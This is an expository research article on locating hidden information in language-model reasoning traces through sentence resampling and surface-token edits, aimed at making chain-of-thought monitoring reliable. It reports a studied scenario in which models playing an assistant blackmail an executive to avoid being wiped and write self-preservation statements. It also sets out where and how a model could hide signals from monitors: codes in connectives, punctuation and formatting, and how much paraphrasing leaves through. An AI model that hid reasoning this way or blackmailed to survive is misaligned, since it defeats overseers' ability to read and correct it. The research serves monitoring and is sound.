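# Locating Hidden Information in Reasoning Traces by Resampling Sentences and Editing Surface Tokens

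## What could be hidden in a reasoning trace, and where would it sit?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many current models write out their working before they give a final answer. They may restate the problem, try an approach, check a sum, or change course. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Traces raise accuracy on hard problems, and people can also inspect them. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads the trace for signs of error or misconduct before anyone relies on the answer.

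Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning trace assumes that a reader can understand from the words whatever in the trace shapes the answer. A long trace contains many surface features, which are properties of the text that can change while the meaning stays the same, such as the use of "so" instead of "therefore" or a blank line between two steps. A model could in principle store a partial result in one of these features and use it later, in which case the assumption would fail. A surface feature, or some other choice in the text, is a hidden carrier if it holds information that the model later uses and a reader would not see.

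Researchers can look for the parts of a reasoning trace that carry hidden information by regenerating one sentence many times and checking how the final answers change. They can also swap synonyms or change punctuation, formatting or spacing while keeping the meaning fixed.

### Text as the only state that survives

Models process text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of blank space. To produce one token, the model runs the whole text so far through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on long lists of numbers called activations. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling step then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the next pass begins.

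Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop in one line. Let S₀ be the prompt and M the model, with the random draw counted as part of M. Then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means "append". M has no input except the text so far. Two runs that arrive at the same text therefore face the same distribution over the next token, whatever internal route brought them there. The same holds for everything further on. The probability of a given final answer is the sum, over all continuations that end in that answer, of the product of their token probabilities, and each factor in each product depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it.

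Modern systems store activations from earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Levy and colleagues point out that the cache only saves computation, because the model would otherwise recompute everything in it from the tokens. It is therefore not a second memory, although it looks like one.

A further restriction is that information travels only upward through a model's layers, as a diagram in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) illustrates. If a useful result first appears at layer 40 of a 60-layer model while it processes one token, only layers 41 to 60 can draw on that result at later tokens. If the problem requires another long round of work starting from the result, the result can return to the bottom layers only through a token that the model writes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses this restriction to define a measure, the length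 of the longest chain of sequential computation that can run between one readable point and the next. In a model that writes token by token, the readable points are the written tokens.

Some designs loosen the restriction. Levy and colleagues mention experiments in which models carry vectors forward in place of words. Text-diffusion models revise a whole block of text over repeated passes, and their hidden serial depth depends on whether a person could interpret the half-finished drafts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that one such model has only 1.1 times the hidden serial depth of a comparable token-by-token model if the drafts are interpretable. If they are not, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes, which is usually 12 to 16 and at most 48.

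The restriction makes ordinary models easier to test, because any information a trace carries forward is in its tokens, which an experimenter can change.

### Memory without explanation

Levy and colleagues argue that even if the text is the model's working memory, reading it does not necessarily reveal the work. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, but would do a good deal of arithmetic between words without recording it, and might use private abbreviations. A visitor could therefore misread the board even though the person needs it to solve the problem.

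Their mathematical example makes the same point and leaves less to intuition. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each comes from multiplying and adding the earlier ones. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that computes them one at a time and appends each to a list needs the whole list to get to 42, but the list contains none of the multiplications. Levy and colleagues also test variations of the program. One computes two numbers per step and writes down only the second, so half the sequence never appears. Another adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads, so its list is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. This version works just as well, but a reader who took the list at face value would be wrong about every number.

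These arguments cover only what the mechanism permits, not how often a trained model does anything similar. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on vast amounts of human writing may make models tend to use words in their ordinary sense. But the gap between memory and explanation does occur in practice. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families on problems where the model needed the trace to reach its answer.

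*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) provides notation for the gap, with X for the prompt, Z for the trace and O for the answer. The prompt influences the trace, and the two together determine the distribution of the answer. The conditional mutual information I(Z;O|X) measures how much information the trace gives about the answer once the prompt is known. If it is zero, no monitor can learn anything more about the answer from the trace than the prompt already gave. If it is large, the trace carries a lot of information about the answer, but the measure counts every dependence alike, including any that runs through commas.

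### Kinds of hidden reasoning

In encoded reasoning, the text carries steps toward the answer through a convention other than the ordinary meaning of its words. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists codebooks and positional rules among the possible conventions. The encoding doesn't have to be disguised. For *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model to write its reasoning in a simple letter cipher, which any reader can immediately see is not plain English.

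Passing on a hidden message is a different skill. The model already has the information and only has to place it inside innocent-looking text. For example, a prompt might supply a list of numbers, which the model then encodes in the formatting of a reply on an unrelated subject. Hiding a message this way is called steganography, and Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, call the skill steganographic messaging.

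Schulz and colleagues distinguish sending a hidden message from steganographic reasoning, in which a model works through one problem inside text that appears to be about another. In one of their test cases, a packing puzzle, the model must choose items that fit under a weight limit, and it tries several combinations before settling on the best. Which combinations it tries is largely arbitrary, so those choices can also serve as a record of a separate running calculation. To send a message, the model only has to write the record, but to reason steganographically it must also read each entry back and compute the next one from it. Schulz and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

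Papers differ in what they call "encoded reasoning". Schulz and colleagues use the term only for illegible reasoning that isn't disguised, while Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, use it for disguised reasoning. Under the broad definition above, steganographic reasoning is encoded reasoning that looks like something else.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) defines invisible reasoning as computation that affects the outcome but takes place in the activations, with no interpretable trace in the output tokens. In the standard example, a model answers more accurately after a fixed string of filler tokens. The string cannot contain a partial result, because it is the same for every question.

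One way to check for the extreme case, in which the trace's tokens don't matter at all, is to give the model the wrong trace. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced each trace with traces of similar length from other questions. On average, the original answer became less probable in every model tested, so the tokens mattered. But the swap also fills the context with material about a different problem, which could make the original answer less probable even if much of the work had been invisible.

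A trace may also have no effect on the answer. In post-hoc reasoning, the model reaches its answer before the trace or early in it, and the rest only justifies that answer. Editing such a trace should not change the answer, but a test that finds no effect cannot by itself distinguish post-hoc reasoning from a trace that accurately reflects the model's reasoning but whose exact wording doesn't matter.

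### Where a signal could sit

Information can be hidden in a reasoning trace only where the model has more than one acceptable way to continue the text, and traces contain many such points.

| Place | The kind of choice | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice | one synonym or another, one stock phrase or another | most sentences |
| Punctuation | an optional comma, a colon or a full stop | most sentences |
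| Capitalisation | upper or lower case where either would pass | potentially any word |
| List style | numbers, bullets or running prose; bold or plain type | each list, item or heading |
| Spacing | the length of a gap, the number of line breaks | between words, sentences or paragraphs |
| Arbitrary content | which case to try first, which example to use | wherever the task leaves options open |

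Punctuation and word choice were already recognised as possible hiding places in 2023. Schulz and colleagues built working codes in capitalisation, bold and similar markup, gaps between words, line breaks and short interjections, as well as in the packing puzzle. Their codes show that a program or a trained model can hide information in these places, but not that one does so unprompted.

Unlike the other rows, arbitrary content is part of what the text states but carries no suspicious meaning. For example, the trace might describe trying the heavy items before the light ones, and a careful rewording would keep that order. An edit that preserves meaning will therefore miss any information hidden in the choice.

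If a trace contains a series of independent free choices, and the i-th has kᵢ options, the trace can store at most the sum of log₂ kᵢ bits. A choice between two options stores one bit, so a trace of 144 sentences with one such choice in each can store up to 144 bits, or 18 bytes. That is enough to single out one message from about 2 × 10⁴³.

A code that preserved the model's usual word frequencies would hold less. If the model normally writes "so" nine times in ten and "therefore" once, such a code would carry about 0.47 bits per choice, or about 68 bits over the whole trace. That is still more than a hidden step might need, since a yes-or-no decision takes one bit and the answer to a five-option question takes 2.3. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to stop a model from hiding a step this way.

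A choice between two synonyms can carry up to one bit of information, but the model may not use it. If the sampling step picks one at random, the choice records nothing about the problem. To pass hidden information through the choice, the model must adjust the synonyms' probabilities according to something it has computed, and later tokens must depend on which synonym appeared. Tests that change a trace mainly address the second condition.

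### From whole traces to single places

The practice of altering a reasoning trace to see what it does goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They collected 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. They then cut traces short, replaced them with filler, or inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. Reliance on the trace varied widely by task. The trace changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds a similar pattern by difficulty, with models bypassing the written steps on easy tasks and following them closely on hard ones.

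Lanham and colleagues tested whether the wording of a reasoning trace hides information that helps the model answer. They had a language model paraphrase the beginning of each trace, first one sentence, then two, and so on. The paraphrasing model did not see the question, so it was unlikely to add helpful information. The original model then finished the trace and answered. If the wording had held useful information, accuracy should have dropped, but it stayed about the same for almost all tasks.

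This was decent evidence about that model, whose traces averaged four sentences, but it doesn't rule out hidden information. The original model wrote the rest of each trace afresh, so it could have put back whatever the paraphrase removed. The experiment measured accuracy, so it would not have detected a signal that changed one wrong answer to another.

Later in 2023, Roger and Greenblatt at Redwood Research asked whether a model could learn to do what Lanham and colleagues had failed to find. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's own. A short biography gave the user's birth year and said whether the user had liked the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model had to work out which of 18 elections this was before it could infer the user's leanings. The model failed without a trace and succeeded with an ordinary one. In the encoded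 version, it wrote a bland opening sentence in place of visible working, and the choice among 18 such sentences stood for the election year.

Models trained this way beat those that answered directly, although two of the six training runs never learned to use the code properly. In a control, models that began with one of the same 18 sentences picked at random did no better than those that answered directly, so the gain came from the match between sentence and year, not from the extra words.

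Roger and Greenblatt also measured how well paraphrasing removes hidden messages. They built the strongest encoders they could, had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the output, and tried to recover the message. Under the best conditions, no more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text survived on average. That is a steep reduction, but the total still grows with the length of the trace. At about 100 characters per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences is about 14 kilobytes long, so the same rate would let through roughly 43 bits.

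Suppose an investigator received the flattering model and knew nothing of its training. Fully rewording its replies should break the link between opening and year, so the model would match users' opinions less often. If the paraphrase preserved the text's apparent meaning, the investigator would learn that something else in the text had mattered. But the drop would look the same whether the carrier was a comma in the last line, a habit of using bold type, or several such features together. If every sentence contained one choice of each kind in the table, a 144-sentence trace would have 864 candidate places. A full rewrite changes nearly all of them at once and gives only one measurement of their combined effect.

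Paraphrasing prefixes of growing length, as Lanham and colleagues did, narrows the position a little, since a drop that begins when the third sentence is paraphrased points toward that sentence. But paraphrasing changes every kind of carrier in the sentence at once. To find where the information sits, an experimenter has to change one part of the trace and keep what comes before it fixed. *Thought Anchors* (2025) and *Thought Branches* (2025) do this by cutting a trace at a chosen sentence and having the same model continue from there many times. Identifying the kind of carrier also requires changing one kind at a time, such as the commas, while keeping others, such as the choice of synonyms, fixed.

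## How does resampling a sentence measure what it contributes to the answer?

When a model continues a reasoning trace from just before a sentence, it often writes a different sentence and may reach a different answer. A hundred of these continuations, called rollouts, give a distribution of answers without the original sentence. Another hundred, started just after the sentence, give the distribution with it. The difference between the two distributions measures what the sentence contributed.

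In *Thought Anchors*, Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy apply this to the question of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 takes three binary digits (110) and each of the other four 6s takes four (0110). In the trace they examine, the model settles early on 20, the result of counting four binary digits for every 6. The share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily between sentences 6 and 12. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal and working from there, and the share jumps.

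The researchers list five sentences the model wrote when it regenerated sentence 13. One proposed the decimal conversion in slightly different words, and another proposed converting the number step by step. Both of their rollouts ended in the correct answer. The other three looked at individual digits or only said that the model would think about the conversion, and their rollouts all ended in a wrong answer.

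### From a cut to a score

Earlier work often used a shortcut, which was to interrupt the trace and make the model answer on the spot. *Thought Anchors* includes this as a baseline. After each sentence, the researchers append a phrase that forces a final answer, and they repeat this 100 times. If Fᵢ is the distribution of forced answers after sentence i, then

forced-answer importance = D(Fᵢ₋₁ ‖ Fᵢ)

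where D is the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over possible answers a,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

with the sum running over all the answers. The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Forcing an answer does not reveal a sentence's effect when that effect depends on work the model has not yet done. For example, sentence 13 in the binary-digits trace only proposes a conversion. The model does not have the result yet, so an answer forced at that point shows no improvement.

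Full rollouts avoid this problem because the model gets to finish its work. Let Aᵢ be the final answer when a rollout starts after sentence i, and A′ᵢ the final answer when it starts before sentence i and the model writes a replacement. Then

resampling importance = D( p(A′ᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ) )

Suppose that only two answers ever appear. With the sentence in place they split 80/20, and without it 50/50. The score is

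0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22 nats

The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.19.

This score has a weakness of its own. The model may write nearly the same sentence again, in which case the replacement tests nothing. Suppose that 60 of the 100 replacements restate the original and lead to the same 80/20 split, while the other 40 say something different and lead to 50/50. The combined split is 68/32, and the score falls from 0.22 to about 0.04. (An appendix to *Thought Anchors* suggests that the unfiltered score may overstate sentences the model tends to repeat. In this example the repeats pull it down.)

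The researchers therefore discard replacements that are too close to the original. They use an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Across all pairs of original and replacement in their data the median similarity was 0.8, and they keep only replacements below it. Writing Tᵢ for the replacement, Sᵢ for the original and ≉ for "differs in meaning from",

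counterfactual importance = D( p(A′ᵢ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ) )

In the example above, the filter leaves the 40 replacements that say something different and restores the score to 0.22.

The filter makes hidden carriers harder to find because it discards replacements that say the same thing in other words, which could show whether wording matters. The replacements it keeps differ from the original in vocabulary, punctuation and length as well as in meaning. A high score therefore identifies a sentence worth examining but doesn't show which of its features affected the answer.

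### Why plans score higher than calculations

Resampling can detect a shift only if the answer is not yet settled, so the researchers looked for problems that the model solved some of the time. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset. They then chose ten hard problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The researchers left out the end of each trace, where more than 98 per cent of rollouts already gave the same answer.

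GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. About a third carried out calculations, a fifth recalled facts, 16 per cent made plans, and 14 per cent expressed doubt or backtracked. Among the common types, planning and backtracking sentences had the highest counterfactual importance, well above calculations and recalled facts. The forced-answer score instead ranked calculations highest. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the same ten questions with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model from a different family, planning and backtracking sentences again had the highest counterfactual importance.

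The two rankings differ because resampling lets the model redo a deleted step, while forcing an answer does not. Once the trace contains a plan to convert 66666 to decimal, the model will almost certainly multiply 6 by 65,536. If an experimenter deletes that multiplication, the model does it again, and the final answers don't change. A forced answer improves only when the numbers are in the trace. Methods that hide part of a finished trace also tend to rank calculations highly. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masks one span at a time and measures how far the probability of the answer drops. Across 13,737 spans, calculation chains were over-represented 11-fold among the critical ones.

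A sentence that performs a calculation can have a low resampling score and still carry hidden information, because resampling detects only what a sentence adds beyond what the model would have written anyway. Calculations are a natural place for a model to store an intermediate value. If the model encodes that value in its wording every time it reaches that point, each replacement sentence will contain the code too, and the answers will not change.

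To check the method, the researchers also blocked all attention from later tokens to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. They compared the results with a version of the resampling score that measures how much one sentence raises or lowers the chance of another appearing later. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces. The average correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This agreement is modest, but blocking attention isolates direct effects, while resampling also counts indirect ones.

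### What it costs and how much noise remains

The rollouts that start after sentence i also serve as the rollouts that start before sentence i+1, so each sentence needs only one new batch of 100. A rollout from the first sentence runs for about the length of the whole trace, and one from near the end is short. If the average rollout is half the length of the trace, the cost for one trace is

144 sentences × 100 rollouts × 2,104 tokens ≈ 30 million tokens

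That is 7,200 times the length of the original trace, and all 20 traces would take about 600 million tokens. Stopping once the answer has settled saves some of these tokens. *Thought Branches*, a follow-up that Macar and Bogdan led, lists the computation required as the method's main limitation and describes the method as better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring.

Even with this much sampling, the estimate for a single sentence is rough. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) calculate how large a change in an answer's probability must be for a comparison to usually detect it. With 50 rollouts on each side, a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 28 percentage points in the least favourable case, where the starting probability is one half. Detecting a change of 10 points would take about 392 rollouts on each side.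 By the same formula, 100 rollouts on each side give the same chance of detecting a change of about 20 points. At 392 rollouts per sentence, an average trace from *Thought Anchors* would require nearly 120 million tokens.

The meaning filter makes the noise worse by discarding replacements. It keeps about half of them across the dataset, but far fewer where the context almost determines the next sentence. *Thought Anchors* warns that scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning. With ten samples on one side of the comparison and 100 on the other, the smallest reliably detectable change is about 46 points by the same formula. Calculations have relatively few replacements that differ in meaning, so their individual scores are among the least certain. Averages by sentence type are more reliable because they pool many sentences.

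### When a deleted idea comes back

Resampling removes a sentence from one place only. The prompt and the earlier sentences that led the model to an idea remain, so the model often reaches the same idea again a little later. In the binary-digits trace, the model multiplies five digits by four to get 20 in sentence 8, restates the result in sentence 11, and returns to it in sentences 42, 64 and 68. If an experimenter replaced sentence 11, the model could still draw the same conclusion later from the multiplication in sentence 8. Sentence 11 might then score close to zero even if the idea influenced the whole trace. *Thought Anchors* did not formally examine this kind of self-repair.

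*Thought Branches* handles the problem by deleting the idea repeatedly until it stops reappearing. The experimenter resamples from the target sentence and finds the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the target. If the similarity is above the median, the idea has reappeared, so the experimenter cuts the trace at that new sentence and resamples from there. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds in which it reappears.

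The researchers then calculate an effect from only those rollouts in which the idea never reappears:

importance++ = D( p(A′ᵢ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(Aᵢ) )

Here Tⱼ is any sentence in the new text from position i onward. Ordinary counterfactual importance applies the condition only to the sentence at position i.

Resilience measures how many times a sentence's content returns after being deleted, and importance++ measures how much the outcome changes once that content is gone. A single resample can't separate the two. A stock phrase may disappear after one round and make no difference. Deleting a plan once may appear harmless because the plan keeps returning, but the outcome may change when it is finally gone.

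The stricter condition causes a problem when a sentence comes close to stating the outcome. For example, if a sentence gives the answer as 20 bits, rollouts without a similar sentence will mostly be ones that ended on another answer, whatever the original sentence contributed. Importance++ would then be high partly because of how the rollouts were chosen. The bias should be weaker for sentences further from the conclusion, such as a general remark about the problem.

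### A test on blackmail

*Thought Branches* applies both measures to a scenario in which language models sometimes use blackmail. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that the company will wipe it at five o'clock, that an executive named Kyle is in charge of the wipe, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some traces contain statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A reader might take such statements as the reason for the blackmail.

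The researchers generated 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. They sampled 100 rollouts per sentence, and another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Self-preservation statements had the lowest resilience of any sentence type in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was around 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points if there were only two, equally likely outcomes. Inserting such statements into a trace also changed the blackmail rate very little.

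Ordinary counterfactual importance would not have revealed this, because it was nearly the same for every type of sentence. Under importance++, sentences that planned the blackmail scored noticeably higher than the others. The selection problem may explain some of that difference, since a trace that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain this way. If rollouts that never mention survival were less likely to end in blackmail, selecting them would tend to raise the score, but it stayed close to zero.

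*Thought Branches* interprets the result as a sign that these statements rationalise the decision more than they cause it. It calls this a null finding and does not claim to have shown that the models lack a drive for self-preservation. Resampling changes the trace but not the prompt, so the model can still read about the planned wipe at every step and could act on it without stating a motive. The experiment measures the effect of the written statements, and it shows that an alarming sentence can have almost no effect on the outcome.

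### Cheaper and more precise versions

One way to save rollouts is to spread them across many traces. *Thought Branches* does this in another experiment, which studies how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped sentences with similar meanings into 32 clusters per résumé and measured how the rate of "yes" decisions changed after a sentence from each cluster. For one résumé, restating the question of whether to interview the candidate raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points. For another, mentioning that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points.

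This gives a good estimate of an idea's usual effect, but it cannot show what happened at a particular sentence of a trace. Clustering by meaning also averages over differences in wording, so it works poorly for finding a hidden carrier.

Other methods avoid resampling. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) uses a single rollout. It selects eight points where the model seemed uncertain or its predictions shifted, and divides the trace into 16-token chunks. At each point, it blocks attention to one earlier chunk and measures how the predictions for the next token change. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this took a median of about 12 seconds per trace. The traces came from problems in the dataset behind *Thought Anchors*, but Chang leaves a direct comparison with resampling to future work. Blocking attention to a chunk at one point also cannot remove information from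 that chunk that the model already absorbed while processing later tokens.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise estimates how earlier parts of a trace affect later parts by intervening on a fixed text, and it lists the compute needed for resampling as a drawback. These methods can show which chunks a finished trace relied on, but they do not show what the model would have written instead, which is the comparison resampling is meant to provide.

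A method that takes less compute could still help researchers choose which sentences to resample intensively. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reduces a trace to a core set of steps by removing the ones it can do without. Among the versions tested, choosing steps by the model's activations left the smallest core. A ranking of this kind could guide the choice of sentences, although a step that seems removable because its meaning is redundant might still have wording that matters.

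Using too few samples introduces another source of error. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) sent two identical batches of requests to a model seconds apart, with the same random seeds. The two batches disagreed on 9 to 23 per cent of the estimates for individual decision points, because standard software can produce slightly different arithmetic results depending on how it groups requests. With single samples, such differences can look like an effect of the text. Software designed to give the same result for every grouping eliminated the disagreement but ran somewhat slower.

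Du and colleagues keep the rollouts but replace the KL divergence with advantage, a measure from reinforcement learning. In the version they mainly use, the advantage of a step is the probability of reaching the trace's original answer after the step, minus the probability before it. Unlike KL divergence, advantage has a sign, which shows whether the step made the original answer more or less likely. Moves from 50/50 to 80/20 and to 20/80 both have a KL divergence of 0.22 nats, but their advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. Shifts among the other answers can also raise the KL divergence, but they leave the advantage unchanged.

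Their method also pools neighbouring steps. It assumes that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps, and it finds the jump locations that best fit the data. If the probability stays level for 25 steps with 50 rollouts each, the estimate uses 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect a jump of 10 percentage points. In simulated traces with no jumps, the method reported a false one less than once in 2,500 traces.

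The assumption fails when a change is gradual. In simulations where the probability climbed evenly over five steps, the method wrongly attributed the climb to a single step 81 per cent of the time. When every step moved the probability by five points, the method almost never marked a step as consequential, because it counted only changes of more than ten points. For the same reason, it would probably miss a hidden signal that a model spread thinly over many sentences.

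Du and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3 models solving mathematics problems and found that few steps change the answer much. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, about 2 per cent of steps did so with extended thinking mode off, and a smaller share did with it on. In the correct traces from thinking mode, steps that managed uncertainty and steps that calculated were the most likely to matter. *Thought Anchors* also ranked uncertainty management high, but it ranked calculations low. The two studies differ in model, in how they divide a trace and in what they count, so they may both be right, but the low rank of calculations is not yet a general fact about reasoning models.

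Du and colleagues also asked whether a reader could find the important steps from the text alone, without rollouts. In one trace, two self-checks looked similar, but the first had no effect, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Language models that read the traces were poor at telling such steps apart. The best model's score was one ninth of the maximum that measurement noise would have allowed, and models trained for the task still did badly on traces that ended correctly. This difficulty is not evidence of a hidden code, because a step's importance depends partly on what the model would have written in its place, which a reader who sees only one trace cannot know.

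## Can resampling separate what a sentence says from how it is worded?

Counterfactual importance discards the replacements that restate a sentence in other words, and those are the ones that could show whether its wording matters.

Same-meaning resampling reverses the filter. The experimenter cuts the trace before a sentence, lets the model continue many times, and keeps only the rollouts that begin by restating the original sentence in other words. In the notation of the earlier scores,

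same-meaning importance = D( p(A′ᵢ | Tᵢ ≈ Sᵢ and Tᵢ ≠ Sᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ) )

where ≈ stands for "means the same as". The second condition drops word-for-word copies, which test nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose a chemistry question has four options and the prompt contains a hint that the answer is B. The trace never mentions the hint, but it includes the sentence "Therefore, the reaction must give off heat." With that sentence, 90 per cent of rollouts end in B. When the model instead writes a sentence with a different meaning, such as a plan to look up the bond energies first, 40 per cent do. The original sentence adds 50 percentage points, but that figure combines the effect of the claim about heat with the effect of its wording.

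Suppose we now keep only replacements with the same meaning, like "So the reaction has to release heat." If 88 per cent of those rollouts end in B, rewording removed only 2 of the 50 points, and the sentence seems to affect the answer through its meaning. If only 45 per cent do, the model answers almost as if the claim about heat were missing, even though it is still in the trace. Something in the original wording would then account for 45 of the 50 points. If we count every answer as either B or not B, the same-meaning score is 0.002 nats in the first case and 0.63 in the second, while the counterfactual score is 0.75 in both.

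These readings depend on how strictly the experimenter defines "the same". *Thought Anchors* used the median similarity as its cutoff, and sentences above it are not necessarily synonymous. An embedding model can rate two sentences as nearly identical when they differ by one digit or by the word "not". Such a pair would make an effect of meaning look like an effect of wording. A language model could filter more strictly by comparing the two sentences and rejecting any pair whose claims or numbers differ.

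Calculations change meaning less often than plans do when the model rewrites them, so same-meaning resampling would have more usable replacements for calculations than for plans. The opposite is true of counterfactual importance, which needs replacements that change the meaning. However, many of the same-meaning calculations may be exact copies of the original.

A same-meaning rate of 88 per cent would not rule out a code in the content itself, such as the order in which the model tries different cases, because every accurate restatement would preserve it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) says that a model could in principle attach secret interpretations to the meanings of its words, but that a very sophisticated scheme of this kind would be hard to stumble upon.

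### What the random draw controls

When the prefix is fixed, the prompt, the earlier sentences and anything the model can compute from them are the same in every run, so only the random draw of tokens determines which sentence the model writes next. This is like a clinical trial that assigns patients to treatments at random. If runs that draw one sentence end in B more often than runs that draw another, by more than chance, the sentence caused the difference. The experimenter can sort the runs by any property of the sentence, including its meaning, without biasing the comparison. Sorting by something that happens later in the run would bias it, and importance++ has this weakness.

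However, resampling randomly selects whole sentences. "So the reaction has to release heat" differs from the original sentence in its connective, verb, use of a comma and length, and the rollouts cannot show which of these differences mattered.

Sorting the replacements by connective doesn't solve this, because each token the model samples affects the ones after it. Suppose that sentences opening with "Therefore" state the amount of heat 70 per cent of the time, and sentences opening with "So" only 20 per cent. If the two groups end differently, the cause could be the stated amount rather than the connective. Replacements that match the original in everything but the connective are rare. If a sentence involves ten independent choices, each between two equally likely options, only one replacement in 512 would match the original in the other nine. In practice, the experimenter has to edit the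 trace by hand to isolate one feature.

### A reliable code comes back in every resample

A larger problem is that a model could write the same hidden signal every time it reaches the same point. The argument for this is deduced from how sampling works, not from experiments.

Suppose the model works out one yes-or-no fact about the problem, which we call its state, from the prompt and the earlier sentences. It records the state in the connective, writing "Therefore" for yes and "So" for no, and later uses the connective to choose an answer. In the chemistry example the state is yes, so the original sentence opens with "Therefore". When the experimenter cuts the trace before that sentence, the model reaches the same state from the same prefix and writes "Therefore" again. Every same-meaning replacement contains the same signal, so 90 per cent of rollouts still end in B, and the test finds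 no effect of wording.

A real code might be less than perfectly reliable. Let r be the probability that the connective matches the state, a the share of rollouts that end in B when it matches, and b the share when it does not, with the meaning unchanged. If the original sentence matched, then

same-meaning rate = r·a + (1 − r)·b

and the shift from the original rate is (1 − r)(a − b). A forced edit that swaps the connective shifts the rate by the full a − b. The table takes a as 90 per cent and b as 40 per cent. It also gives the information that the connective stores about the state, assuming that yes and no are equally common across problems.

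| How often the connective matches the state | Information stored | Shift from same-meaning resampling | Shift from a forced edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 25 points | 50 points |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 12.5 points | 50 points |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 5 points | 50 points |
| 98% | 0.86 bits | 1 point | 50 points |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 points | 50 points |

Resampling detects less as the connective stores more information. The shift is the largest in the table when the connective matches the state only half the time and so stores no information.

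Common sampling settings make this worse. *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* both use a top-p value of 0.95, so at each step the model draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent. If "Therefore" has a probability of 98 per cent, it is the only token left to draw. A code that was 98 per cent reliable becomes perfectly reliable, and the one-point shift in the table disappears.

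In the worked example, the rate could fall from 90 to 45 per cent only if at least half of the same-meaning replacements lost some of the original's effect, even if B never appeared without that effect. So the model does not usually write the effective wording at that point. Unless the original was a rare slip, this result counts against a reliable code and suggests that a chance choice of words changed the course of the trace. A rate of 88 per cent, which seemed to suggest that the effect came from the meaning, is close to what a reliable code would produce.

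To flip a reliable signal, the experimenter has to use wording that the model would not have written there. One way is a forced edit, such as replacing "Therefore" with "So", but this works only if the experimenter has guessed which feature carries the signal.

The other way is to take a sentence with the same meaning from a run in a different state. For example, the experimenter could change the prompt so that the state becomes "no", let the model make the same claim about heat, and copy that sentence into the original trace. The copied sentence contains the opposite signal, and the experimenter doesn't have to guess where in the sentence the model put it.

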